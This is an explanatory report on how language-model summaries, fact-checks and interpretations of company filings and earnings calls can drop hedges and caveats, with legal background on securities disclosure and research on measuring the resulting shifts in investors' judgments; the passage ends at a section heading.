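# Risks to Retail Investors from Language Models That Summarise, Check and Interpret Financial Information

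## Company statements, retail investors and the language models between them

Retail investors are individuals who invest their own money in shares, funds and other assets, unlike pension funds, banks and other institutions that invest professionally. They rely, directly or indirectly, on what companies publish about themselves to decide what to buy. Much of this material is about things the company does not yet know, so the company qualifies it with words such as "may", "we expect" and "subject to approval". Many investors now get this information through a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT. A language model is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and produces new text in response to a question or instruction.

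A language model can turn a qualified statement into a firm one, and an investor may then buy or sell because of a promise the company never made. Linguists call such a qualification a hedge. The word always has that meaning here, not its usual financial meaning of a position that offsets the risk of another position.

### What companies publish

Company disclosure is the information a company releases to investors, whether by law or by choice. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets, requires most public companies to file an annual report on Form 10-K and a shorter quarterly report on Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters of the financial year. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit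 Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026).

The annual report follows a fixed order of topics, which the SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q* explains item by item for investors. The report includes numbers that an outside accountant has audited. Item 7, the management's discussion and analysis (MD&A), is mostly prose in which managers explain the results in their own words. They must describe known trends and uncertainties that could materially affect the business, along with the estimates and assumptions behind the accounts, so the MD&A will contain many hedges. The quarterly report has a shorter MD&A.

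The law forbids companies to make materially false or misleading statements in these reports, or to omit material information that readers need to avoid being misled. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must both certify each report's accuracy. The SEC sets the topics and reviews filings, but does not vouch for their contents. These safeguards apply to the text that the company files, whereas a machine-made summary of that text is a new document that no executive has certified.

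Companies also discuss their results on earnings calls, which are telephone or web conferences usually timed to the release of results. Managers present the figures and then take questions. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) follows this format. Alphabet offers the written transcript only as a convenience and refers investors to the recording for the full version. Answers on a call are partly improvised, and a speaker may qualify a forecast several sentences after giving it. A person or program extracting the forecast can easily leave out the qualification.

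### Three jobs for a model

Investors use language models to summarise, check and interpret this material. Summarising turns a long document into a short one. Checking means judging whether a claim, often someone else's, is true, false or not settled by the evidence. Interpreting means explaining what a statement implies for an investor's decision to buy or sell.

A reader can in principle verify a model's summary by comparing it with the original document. The same is true when a model checks a claim, provided the reader knows which document the model relied on. Interpretation is harder to verify because even a good answer must draw on information outside the document, such as how an industry works or what the investor already owns. MoneySense's *Using AI for investing*, an official Singaporean guide, lists summarising annual reports among the tasks retail investors give chatbots, along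 with explaining product risks and comparing investments. It accepts summarising as a reasonable use and tells readers to check the result against official sources, since a model can produce convincing text that is wrong.

One product often summarises, checks and interprets financial information, and a user can go from asking "what did they report?" to "is that good?" without noticing that the task has changed.

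### Where investors meet them

Retail investors most obviously encounter these models in general chatbots. In May 2026 OpenAI previewed a feature that lets users link their bank and brokerage accounts to ChatGPT and ask about them, and in June it extended the feature to its Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States (*A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT*, 2026). ChatGPT can read a user's balances and investments but cannot change anything in the accounts. OpenAI worked with more than 50 finance professionals to grade the answers, and the default model at launch scored 79 out of 100. The score covers personal finance tasks and combines quality with accuracy, so it does not separately measure how faithfully the model reports company statements. Katanich's *Personal finance and AI* quotes Gaby Diamant, the head of the investment research firm BridgeWise, who expects made-up answers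 especially when people ask about lesser-known companies. Diamant sells a competing product, but small companies are also the ones for which investors have the fewest other sources to compare.

Brokers have added language models to their trading apps. Robinhood, an American broker, offers two tools to subscribers who pay $5 a month. Robinhood's *Cortex Digests* describes short, plain-language summaries of what may be moving a share price or a customer's whole portfolio, which the software compiles from market data, news, research reports and analysts' ratings. Several of those inputs are already interpretations of company statements. If a news story leaves out a qualification that the company included, the model can restore it only if the original statement is also among its inputs.

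The second tool, Cortex, is an assistant that answers questions and can draft an order, which the customer must review and submit. Robinhood states that Cortex gives no buy or sell recommendations and does not predict prices, but that limit is hard to keep in practice. Axios' *Robinhood bets on the future of retail investing* (2025) reports a demonstration in which Cortex was asked to "find five stocks that have been unfairly punished by the market", a request that requires a view on what the shares should be worth. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), sets out a five-step scale from AI as a tool to AI that acts continuously while a person watches. Cortex's draft orders fit the fourth step, where the software prepares an action and a person authorises it, so a customer who misses a wrong interpretation can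 trade on it with one tap.

Finance websites can show a language model's output next to its source. Google Finance carries live earnings calls with audio, a synchronised transcript and what Google calls AI-generated insights, including annotated highlights. Google says an "At a glance" panel updates before, during and after the call, drawing on news reports and analysts' reactions. A reader who doubts a highlight can at least check the transcript beside it. The site also offers some interpretation. *Our latest Google Finance upgrades, including a new app* (Tee, 2026) describes AI-powered "key moments" that explain why a stock moved. Such explanations make causal claims that the company's own filing may not contain.

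Some people who search Google only for today's share price get a generated summary without asking for one. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Shows AI Overviews Above Stock Charts For Stock Price Queries* (2026) found that in August 2026 Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries on its search results page, began to appear above the stock chart when someone searched for a share by its ticker. The site's writer reproduced the effect and thought it made the results less relevant.

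Checking is most visible on social media. On X, users reply to a post with a question such as "@grok is this true?", and the platform's assistant, Grok, answers in public. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied a sample of these requests from January and February 2026. Half of the answers arrived within 59 seconds. Of the 29,294 questioned posts in the final sample, a keyword classifier placed 2,327 under economy and business, a category much wider than company statements. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches, which gave the person who asked no way to find the original wording.

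OpenAI says more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT questions about money, though that includes household budgets as well as shares. In a 2026 survey of 1,000 British retail investors by the fund manager Fidelity International, 23% said they used generative AI to help inform investment decisions, according to IFA Magazine's *One in four UK retail investors now use AI*. Neither figure measures how many people read a company's statements through a model.

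### An invented example: Halden Bio

Halden Bio is a fictional small company with one drug in development. Its quarterly report contains this sentence: "We believe the data may support a filing in the second half, subject to discussions with the regulator." A filing here is an application for permission to sell the drug.

The sentence is hedged in several places. "We believe" presents the claim as the managers' opinion, and "may" makes it only a possibility. Saying the data may "support" a filing does not commit Halden to one. The last clause makes everything depend on talks with a regulator that Halden does not control and that could, for example, ask for another trial.

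An investor's app condenses the report to "Halden to file in second half", which in headline English means the filing is scheduled. The summary keeps the company, the act and the date but omits the opinion, the possibility and the condition. Lack of space does not explain the omissions, since "Halden may file in second half if regulator talks go well" is only five words longer.

Next, somebody posts that "Halden will file this year", and another user asks a checker whether this is true. The checker finds Halden's sentence and marks the claim true. But the claim is about the future, and a company's belief that something may happen cannot establish that it will. The checker should have returned a non-directional verdict, which reports the evidence as insufficient or conflicting, rather than a directional one such as "true". The post may also have the date wrong. If Halden's financial year runs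 from July to June, its "second half" begins in January, so a claim posted in October about "this year" refers to the wrong months.

Finally, an investor who is thinking of buying asks an assistant how things look, and it answers that approval is on track. Halden said nothing about approval. The company does the filing, but the regulator decides later whether to approve, and it may refuse. "On track" also implies a timetable and progress along it, and Halden's sentence gave neither. Halden mentioned the regulator as the reason for doubt, but the assistant's answer makes it a source of reassurance.

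Halden might still file in September and win approval the following year. The three outputs would still have misreported its statement, and an investor who relied on them would have taken a risk that the software had left out of the company's account.

### Source hedges and model hedges

Halden's "may" is a source hedge, a qualification in the original statement that limits what the speaker is committed to. A model hedge is a qualification that the language model adds to express its own uncertainty. "Halden will file in the second half, though I may not have the latest information" contains a model hedge but omits the source hedges. "Halden believes its data may support a filing in the second half, depending on talks with the regulator" keeps the source hedges and adds no model hedge. The second answer is better, although a reader skimming for signs of caution in the assistant might prefer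 the first.

Short answers blur the difference between a company's uncertainty and a model's. If an assistant replies "Halden may file in the second half", the reader cannot tell whether the uncertainty is the company's or the model's. This matters because an investor can clear up the model's uncertainty by opening the quarterly report, but Halden's will last until the company has talked to the regulator.

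*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) tested ChatGPT on 40 news headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT labelled three of the 20 true headlines as true and four as false, and gave uncertain answers on the other 13. These answers often included the words "It is possible that" and a statement that it had no information on the event. This hedging reflected the limits of the model's knowledge, since the headlines were true. Forcing the model to answer only "true" or "false" did not improve its overall accuracy.

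Grok in 2026 gave firm answers more often. Across the 24,439 posts for which Wack and Warren recovered an answer, it rated 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to give a verdict on 2.1%. The mixed and declined answers are the closest measure of hedging in these data, but an imprecise one, because a mixed verdict can mean either that Grok was noncommittal or that it confidently reported that the post was half right. Another language model sorted the answers into these classes, and it chose "mixed" more often than the two human coders who checked a sample of its work. The 2023 and 2026 results don't show a trend, because one set of researchers picked the headlines and the other used whatever users had happened to question.

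A standing disclaimer belongs to neither class. Robinhood says it does not guarantee the accuracy of its digests, and this notice covers every digest, whatever information the model had. A customer who reads it under "Halden to file in second half" learns that the line could be wrong, but not that the filing depends on the regulator.

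## What a hedge commits a company to

Because of the hedges, Halden Bio's managers vouched for little more than their own belief about the drug data. Different hedges limit a company's commitment in different ways, so a summary can keep one limit and drop another. Omitting "subject to" will usually harm the reader more than omitting "about".

### Six kinds of hedge and a deletion test

Source hedges come in at least six kinds. The examples below are invented, except for the last answer, which an executive gave on a real earnings call.

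| Kind | The company's words | A summary without the hedge | What the company now appears to vouch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | "The new plant may open in June." | The new plant opens in June. | An event that was only a possibility |
| Condition | "We will pay a special dividend, subject to our lenders' consent." | The company will pay a special dividend. | The payment, whatever the lenders decide |
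| Opinion | "We believe our pricing is lawful." | The company's pricing is lawful. | The legal position, as well as its own view of it |
| Approximation | "We run about 400 stores." | The company runs 400 stores. | An exact count |
| Time limit | "As of 31 March, we had not drawn on our credit line." | The company has not drawn on its credit line. | The position today |
| Non-answer | Asked about mergers: "we continue to evaluate opportunities." | The company plans acquisitions. | A plan it never confirmed |

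The first five rows use a deletion test, in which the reader removes the qualifying words from a company's statement. If what remains commits the company to more, the deleted words were a source hedge, and a summary without them misreports the statement. The test does not assess whether the statement is true.

Phrases such as "up to" can hedge a claim without expressing doubt. A company that plans to buy back "up to $50 million" of its shares can stop at $5 million, but without "up to" it has announced the full sum. The word "may" doesn't always express doubt either. In "holders may convert their notes at any time", it grants a right, so deleting it changes the claim rather than strengthening it. When a sentence contains several hedges, as Halden's did, each needs to be deleted separately, because a sentence that has lost one hedge can still sound cautious if the others remain.

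A non-answer has no hedging words to remove, so the test is whether the summary contains an answer that the manager never gave. The exchange in the last row comes from *EvasionBench* (Ma, Lin and Yang, 2026), a collection of questions and answers from earnings calls. An analyst asked how management saw its balance sheet and its opportunities, given joint ventures and mergers in the industry. The executive replied that management thought about such things a lot, praised the company's cash position and said it continued to evaluate opportunities. Summarising this reply as "The company plans acquisitions" would add a decision that the executive had not disclosed.

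### What the safe harbor protects

American companies hedge partly because it can protect them from lawsuits. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, a rule that shields companies from liability if they meet its terms. It applies to private lawsuits under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main federal law on share trading. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 78u–5* covers projections of revenue, earnings, dividends and similar items, management's plans and objectives, statements of future performance (including those in the MD&A) and the assumptions behind any of these.

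A company can qualify in two main ways. The first is to identify the statement as forward-looking and attach "meaningful cautionary statements identifying important factors" that could make the results differ materially. The second applies if the plaintiff fails to prove that an executive officer made or approved the statement with actual knowledge that it was false or misleading. The statute joins the two with "or", so on its wording a company with good enough cautions does not have to defend what its officers knew.

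The word "may" alone therefore gives a company little of the protection that cautionary language can provide. The company has to name what could go wrong, and it often does so a long way from the forecast. For oral statements, the risks can be listed in a separate document, as long as the speaker says that the statement is forward-looking and that results might differ materially, and refers listeners to that document. The document must be readily available, and anything filed with the SEC qualifies. Alphabet's head of investor relations did this on the company's April 2018 earnings call by referring listeners to the risk factors in the 2017 annual report. If a model summarises only the transcript of such a call, its input includes the forecast and the reference to the other document, but none of the risks listed there.

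How specific a caution must be to count as "meaningful" is open to argument. In *Asher*, the court held that shareholders could demand internal documents to test a company's cautions unless those cautions had named the risk that materialised. Paul, Weiss, a law firm that defends companies in such suits, reported in 2007 that some commentators had feared *Asher* would make the safe harbor useless and discourage forecasts, but that this had not happened.

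The safe harbor also has gaps that the wording of a statement does not reveal. It excludes statements in financial statements prepared under standard accounting rules, statements made in connection with an initial public offering, and statements by companies that issue penny stock (very low-priced shares). The words "we expect" therefore have legal protection in a large company's quarterly report that they lack in an initial public offering. The safe harbor also does not create a duty to update a forecast. A model that retrieves a February forecast in October may be repeating something that managers no longer believe, so the forecast's date is a more useful caution to the reader than any hedge in its wording.

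### How the risk moves to the investor

A hedge can move the risk of a bad forecast from the company to the investor. Suppose a company forecasts revenue of $100 million but takes in $70 million, and an investor loses $1,000 when the shares fall. If the company gave no cautions, the investor can try to recover the money by proving that an executive knew the forecast was false, along with the other elements of fraud. If the company had warned that one customer accounted for a third of its sales, and that customer left, the case will probably fail at the start.

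That can be a fair exchange, because an investor who reads the warning can pay less for the shares, buy fewer or stay away. If a summary drops the warning, the investor bears the loss without having seen it, but the company keeps its protection. The warning is still in the filing, where the statute directs a court to look when the company asks for a dismissal. Any claim against whoever supplied the summary is a separate matter.

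### What "we believe" still promises

Opinions need their own rule because many concern the present, which the safe harbor does not cover. The U.S. Supreme Court set one in *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had said in the registration statement for a share offering that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued Omnicare, and pension funds that had bought the shares argued that the company had been taking illegal payments from drug manufacturers. The funds sued under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes a company liable for a false or misleading registration statement even if it acted innocently. An appeals court had ruled that the funds needed to show only that the opinion was wrong.

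The Supreme Court disagreed, giving the example of a chief executive who says her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a competitor released a sharper set a month earlier, she has made an untrue statement of fact, even if she didn't know about it. If she says "I believe" they have the highest resolution, her statement is true, because she did believe it. The deletion test has legal consequences here, because removing "I believe" turns an honest mistake into a false statement of fact.

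A speaker who says "I believe" must still hold the belief. If she adds "because we use a patented technology", the technology must be patented. She also needs the kind of basis a reasonable investor would expect. A company that sincerely calls its conduct lawful can therefore mislead investors if it didn't consult a lawyer or went against its lawyers' advice. It need not disclose every doubt, however. In the Court's example, a company may leave out that one junior lawyer disagreed with six senior colleagues.

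Justice Scalia agreed that a sincere but mistaken opinion is not a false statement of fact, but thought his colleagues read too much into statements of opinion. He argued that a director who writes "we believe our conduct is lawful" might be relying on industry practice or regulators' advice, and that few people would assume the company had carried out a legal investigation. The summary "Omnicare believes it complies with the law" keeps the hedge, but its readers still can't tell how much work went into forming that belief.

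The legal standard in the judgment also assumes an investor who reads each statement "in light of all its surrounding text, including hedges, disclaimers" and conflicting information, and who knows the customs of the industry. Somebody reading a one-line digest has none of that context, so a court's finding that the filing was fair to a reader of the whole document will not help them.

### Half-truths and silence

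The ban on misleading omissions rests partly on the SEC's Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule for share trading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether the rule covers a company that leaves a subject out entirely. Macquarie owned a business that stored heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of around 3%. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for shipping fuel, to take effect by 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss it in its offering documents. In February 2018 Macquarie announced that customers were renting less storage, and its shares fell 41%.

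The Court ruled unanimously that a half-truth can support a private claim under this part of Rule 10b-5, but a pure omission, where the speaker says nothing on the subject, cannot. It used an earlier definition of half-truths as statements that are true as far as they go "while omitting critical qualifying information". Companies must still follow the disclosure rules, which the SEC can enforce, and section 11 separately covers required facts missing from a registration statement.

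A summary that reports the special dividend but omits the lenders' consent closely resembles a half-truth. A company's silence causes a different problem, because no summary can preserve a qualification that the company never wrote. If an investor in 2017 had asked a model whether those offering documents mentioned the sulphur limit, the correct answer would have been no, which the investor could easily have taken to mean that there was no problem.

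### Warnings that fit every company

"Actual results may differ materially from our expectations" is, at least formally, a hedge by the deletion test, but investors learn almost nothing from it. The safe harbor requires a warning of this kind with oral forecasts, so careful companies give it whether their prospects are good or bad. A summary can safely leave it out and use the space for a condition specific to the company, such as a lender's consent.

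At a February 2023 hearing about Facebook's disclosures, a federal appeals judge called the company's boilerplate risk warnings "so general" that they were "just not very helpful" (Atkins, 2023, *9th Circ. Judges Doubt Meta's 'Boilerplate' Risk Disclosures*). A rough test for boilerplate is whether the sentence would read just as well in a competitor's report. This works for stock phrases but can fail badly for risk factors. Facebook's warning about misuse of user data would have suited any social network, but the misuse had already happened at Facebook.

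### When "may" describes something that has happened

Google discovered in 2018 that a flaw in its Google+ social network had exposed users' private data for three years. Shareholders who later sued alleged that an internal memo to executives described this and other weaknesses, along with the expected consequences of disclosing them. Alphabet, Google's parent, then filed quarterly reports in April and July stating that there had been "no material changes" to its risk factors. It had warned in those factors that concerns about privacy and data security could damage its reputation and results. The Wall Street Journal first reported the flaw in October, and Alphabet's shares fell on three consecutive days.

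The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed the claims over those two reports to proceed in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021). The court held that a warning that a risk "could" or "may" occur can mislead a reasonable investor if the company knows it already has. Alphabet had argued that engineers fixed the flaw before the reports came out and that no sensitive financial or medical data had leaked. The court rejected both arguments, reasoning that Alphabet's business depended on trust and that fixing the flaw did not undo three years of exposure.

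The court held that the remarks on the earnings call that pointed to the old risk factors were not misleading, because they did not include the assurance that nothing had changed. It also distinguished an earlier case against Tesla, which had warned of future difficulties but acknowledged that it had already faced similar ones. The judges declined to follow an unpublished decision of the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, which had held that a warning about future harm is generally not a statement about the present.

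Facebook's 2016 annual report raised the same issue. It warned that a failure to prevent improper access to user data "could result in the loss or misuse of such data". The shareholders' complaint alleged that Facebook staff noticed in September 2015 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica was receiving vast amounts of user data, and that Facebook learned in June 2016 that the firm was still using it in breach of Facebook's policies. The majority in the Ninth Circuit's *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc* (2023) followed the Alphabet ruling and found that the shareholders had adequately alleged falsity, though one judge dissented on this point. The Justice Department later supported the shareholders before the Supreme Court, arguing that a warning that conceals past occurrences can mislead even if they are not certain to harm the business.

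The Supreme Court heard the case and then dismissed it without ruling, which left the appeals decision in place. In the Northern District of California's *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026), the trial judge dismissed part of the shareholders' latest complaint and let the rest continue. Courts assume at this stage that the facts shareholders allege are true, so all these rulings settle what can mislead but do not establish that either company committed fraud.

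After the Alphabet decision, Morrison Foerster's *De-Risking Your Risk Disclosures* advised companies to consider another hedge, a disclaimer that a listed risk may already have materialised. This may help companies in court, but it leaves investors knowing even less about which listed risks have materialised.

A faithful summary of Facebook's report would have kept the word "could", and a checker comparing the two would have found no error. Deleting the word would have overstated what Facebook had said but, if the allegations are right, brought the summary closer to the facts. Keeping a company's hedges makes a summary faithful to what the company said, but a model needs other evidence to detect whether a hedge is misleading. The Guardian had reported Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in December 2015, more than a year before the annual report came out. A good summary could have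 given Facebook's warning as written and added the Guardian's report, attributed to the newspaper.

### Measuring hedges by counting words

Researchers comparing thousands of statements cannot apply a deletion test by hand. A faster substitute is a word list that counts "might" and "perhaps" as doubt, and "always" and "absolutely" as certainty. Chen (2026), in *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, tested this method on 32,625 sentences from 85 interviews with four public commentators on economics, investing and geopolitics, including the hedge fund founder Ray Dalio. The sample contains no company filings, but filings use the same grammar.

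In Chen's word counts, speakers appeared more certain when they were more pessimistic. For Dalio, the monthly correlation between negative and emphatic words was 0.851, where 1 is a perfect match. When Chen had a language model classify every sentence in context, the correlation fell to 0.206, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero with 21 months of data. Two established word lists from psychology and linguistics gave the same strong correlations as Chen's own, so the problem was not specific to Chen's list.

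When Dalio described himself as "never absolutely totally confident", the list counted "never" and "absolutely" as signs of certainty. It also counted "certain" in "a certain body" and ignored the "sort of" in "sort of clear". Of the 547 Dalio sentences that the list marked as highly certain, the model classed 223 differently, 135 as hedged and 88 as neutral.

The replacement measure has weaknesses too. Chen had no human labels to check the model against, and compared it only with a second model. The two models gave similar average correlations on ten samples of 100 sentences, but they may still have disagreed on individual sentences. In those samples, negative sentences were hardly more likely than others to be hedged, although Chen's monthly figures had linked pessimism with hedging for three of the four speakers. The evidence against word lists is stronger than the evidence for any new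 account of how pessimists talk.

Counting hedge words also fails to show when a summary has moved a hedge from one claim to another. If "Sales may fall, but the dividend is safe" is summarised as "Sales will fall, but the dividend may be safe", the count is the same because each sentence contains one "may", but the doubt is now about the dividend instead of sales.

### Measuring whether a manager answered

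EvasionBench, by Ma and colleagues, labels replies to analysts' questions by how evasive they are. An earlier study they cite found that analysts get no answer to about 11% of their questions on earnings calls. Ma and colleagues started from 22.7 million question-and-answer pairs, dated 2002 to 2022, and used three labels. A direct reply fully addresses the core of the question. An intermediate reply gives related material but sidesteps what the analyst asked. A fully evasive reply refuses to answer, ignores the question or changes the subject. For example, an executive who was asked for a preview of new products said investors would have to see them when they came out.

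One person labelled the 1,000 test examples, and a second independently labelled 100 of them. They agreed on 89, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.835, a measure that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Ten of the 11 disagreements involved the intermediate label. An earlier attempt with five labels produced a kappa below 0.5, so people can tell an answer from a refusal quite reliably but struggle with finer grades of evasion.

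Models had similar trouble. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time of the tests but since superseded, scored 91.5 out of 100 on fully evasive replies, 82.4 on direct ones and 79.3 on intermediate ones. These are F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on direct replies than on intermediate ones. Eva-4B, a small model the team trained for the task, had the best overall score, 84.9.

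About half of Eva-4B's 152 errors were direct answers that it marked as intermediate, typically because the executive had given a clear answer but hedged it. In one case, an analyst asked whether something was still expected to occur, and the executive replied, "We do expect it to occur soon." The human label was direct, but Eva-4B marked the answer as intermediate.

The definitions make this confusion easy because they list "I think", "it's possible" and conditional phrasing as signs of an intermediate answer. Managers often have to speak that way when they do not know what will happen. A tool that flags every such reply as evasive would rate an executive who honestly says "we expect" below one who makes a baseless promise.

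## How summaries drop the qualifications

A model that can identify a caveat may still leave it out of a summary, because a filing contains more facts than the summary has room for. Models are especially likely to omit caveats, even when the caveats matter as much as the figures they qualify.

### What a length limit does

Suppose Marlow Pumps, another invented company, reports that its quarterly revenue rose 12%, from $50 million to $56 million. In its MD&A, the company explains that $4 million of the increase came from a business it bought in January. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 30% to 31%, but only because of a one-off refund from a supplier. Marlow also has a record order book of $80 million, but one customer can cancel a quarter of it without penalty.

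An app with room for three facts shows "Revenue up 12%", "Gross margin up to 31%" and "Record $80 million order book". All three are true, and together they suggest that the company is growing fast and becoming more profitable. But according to the full passage, the existing business grew 4%, the margin would have stayed flat without the refund, and the company could lose $20 million of orders.

If a model ranks facts one at a time, it favours headline figures over caveats. A caveat such as "$4 million came from an acquisition" makes sense only beside the figure it qualifies, "Revenue rose 12%". In a three-item summary, listing both as separate items leaves room for only one other headline figure. If the model drops the caveat instead, the reader can't tell, because three good figures look the same whether or not the source qualified them.

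Dropping qualifications can also make a company look worse than it is. If profit fell 40% because of a one-off tax charge, a summary that leaves out the charge will alarm people for no good reason.

### Decontextualisation and hallucination

Decontextualisation means keeping a headline fact while dropping the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret it. It differs from hallucination, which is a claim in a model's output that the source contradicts or does not support. Every line of the Marlow summary matches a statement in the filing, so the summary contains no hallucinations. Its fault is that it leaves out necessary context, much like the half-truths that securities law forbids.

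A missing hedge is easier to spot when it was part of the claim itself. A line-by-line comparison would show that "Halden to file in second half" has lost the company's "may". *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the American bank BNY, counts such errors as hallucinations. It lists ten kinds of error in financial summaries. One is "omission of qualifiers", which turns tentative claims into definite ones, as when "may acquire" becomes "will acquire". Another is over-generalisation. In the paper's example, the use of digital advice tools rose 12% among retail clients in Asia-Pacific in one quarter, and a summary might report a 12% rise everywhere. The other eight include swapped companies, wrong numbers, lost negations and invented causes.

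A grading checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) also has a separate set of six questions about certainty, including whether a summary omits words such as "may" and whether it presents a speculative idea as an established fact.

Pawar and colleagues' work shows that a bank's researchers take dropped qualifiers seriously, but it does not report how often each kind of error occurs. They did find that asking a model again gives little protection. When they had models summarise invented financial passages ten times each, all ten versions had roughly the same meaning for 99% of the passages with a hallucinated summary. However, their similarity measure compares overall meaning and might overlook a change from "may" to "will".

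### Measuring a changed judgment

The most direct evidence on company reports comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*. They collected 300 MD&A sections from quarterly reports and 297 earnings-call transcripts for the first three quarters of financial year 2025, all from companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large American companies. They instructed GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to reduce each document to 20 bullet points, with one fact per bullet, and to keep the most material facts. Marlow's caveats would be dropped under these instructions. The summaries were 4% to 5% as long as the originals.

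A second model then acted as the investor. It read either the source or the summary and gave probabilities for three outcomes over the next quarter: "bear" (the shares lose more than 5%), "bull" (they gain more than 5%) and "neutral" (anything between). The researchers instructed it to use only the text it was given. They averaged its probabilities over three readings of each text and ran the experiment with each of two decision models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5.

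A decision flip is a change in the investment judgment when the reader sees a summary instead of the source. Here it occurs when the most probable label changes:

Flip rate = documents whose top label changed ÷ all documents

The second measure, total variation distance (TVD), shows how far the probabilities moved. With a prime (′) marking the probability after reading the summary:

TVD = ½ × ( |bear′ − bear| + |neutral′ − neutral| + |bull′ − bull| )

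Suppose the source leads to probabilities of 20% bear, 45% neutral and 35% bull, and the summary leads to 10%, 35% and 55%. The total variation distance (TVD) is half of 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20, or 0.20, and the label flips from neutral to bull. The label can also flip when the TVD is small. If neutral leads bull by 46% to 44%, moving two points from neutral to bull is enough. A fall in the bull probability from 90% to 60% gives a much larger TVD but leaves the label unchanged.

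Summaries flipped 31.5% of the MD&A judgments and 24.9% of those on earnings calls. Some flips would have happened anyway, because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. When the decision models reread the source, 7.0% of MD&A judgments and 5.7% of earnings-call judgments flipped. The average TVD for MD&As was 0.153 with summaries and 0.050 with rereading. For earnings calls, it was 0.128 with summaries and 0.041 with rereading.

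The main limit of these figures is that both investors were models. A person might know the company already, distrust a short summary or be more easily impressed by one, so 31.5% is not an estimate of how many people would change their minds. A flip is also not necessarily a mistake, because the benchmark was the model's reading of the full document, which could be wrong about where the shares were heading.

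### What the summaries had left out

Lee and colleagues used a model to split the documents into single facts and sort them into three groups. Headline facts carry the main signal, such as a rise in revenue. Context facts change how a reader should interpret a headline fact, for instance by giving a cause, a comparison or a condition. The rest is boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the MD&A sections but only 9% of those in the summaries. Summaries of earnings calls lost less context. The calls are shorter, so more of their facts fit into 20 bullets.

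The researchers then added the missing context facts to the summaries that had caused a flip. In 37% of the MD&A cases, the decision model returned to the judgment it had made from the source. It did so in only 16–19% of cases when they instead added the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts from the same filing, so the extra length does not explain the whole recovery. The gap was narrower for calls, at 33% against 19–27%. Missing context is therefore a cause of flips, but apparently not the only one, since 63% of the flipped MD&A judgments stayed flipped after the context was restored.

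The choice of model also affects the judgment a summary leads to. When four models summarised the same documents, the summaries of any two led to the same judgment only about 75% of the time on average. Some models' summaries made judgments more bearish and others made them more bullish. Two investors who read the same company's report through different apps could come away with different impressions and have no reason to suspect the app.

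The team varied the summary limit from five bullets to 40 on a subset of 150 documents. Longer summaries changed the probabilities less, but even at 40 bullets the flip rate remained well above the rate for rereading.

### Two repairs and what they leave unrepaired

One fix changes only the prompt, asking the model to keep the comparison, caveat or offsetting fact needed to interpret each point, still in 20 bullets. Flips fell to 21.2% for MD&A and 22.1% for calls, though the improvement on calls was too small to rule out chance. The prompt also tells the model that someone will make a bear, neutral or bull judgment from its bullets, and asks it to preserve the direction of the source. Some of the gain may come from these test-specific instructions, in which case an app's general-purpose summaries would improve less.

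The other repair is to have an AI agent, a model that can use tools, audit two competing summaries. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each write one with the caveat-keeping prompt. The agent finds points on which the summaries differ, searches the source for the relevant words and reads short passages around them. After at least four such checks, it picks the summary that overclaims less. It cannot edit either one, because in early trials its edits tended to break the context that the summaries had preserved.

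Lee and colleagues give an example from an earnings call by Lockheed Martin, the American defence company. Managers said the opportunity in Golden Dome, a planned missile-defence system, was fluid and could not yet be quantified. They also said they could not guarantee that older programmes would have no further problems, despite the charges already taken on them. GPT-5.4-mini wrote "Munitions and Golden Dome are the main new upside" and left out the warning about older programmes. DeepSeek wrote that Golden Dome could not be quantified until its design and budget were settled, and it kept the warning. The audit selected DeepSeek's summary. Gemini's judgment was neutral when it was given either the source or DeepSeek's summary, but bullish when it was given GPT-5.4-mini's. Both summaries were produced with a prompt requesting caveats, so the request alone was not enough to keep the warning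 in GPT-5.4-mini's summary.

The researchers also tried merging two models' plain summaries into one, without checking the source.

| What the decision model read | MD&A judgments flipped | Earnings-call judgments flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The source again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Two plain summaries merged into one | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| A summary from the caveat-keeping prompt | 21.2% | 22.1% |
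| The summary chosen by the audit | 19.5% | 19.9% |

The audit had the lowest average rates, but its lead over the caveat-keeping prompt could be due to chance. The prompt, which is the simpler repair, therefore seems to provide most of the benefit for MD&A. With either repair, about a fifth of the judgments still flipped, roughly three or more times the rate for rereading.

### Claims get stronger without any cut in length

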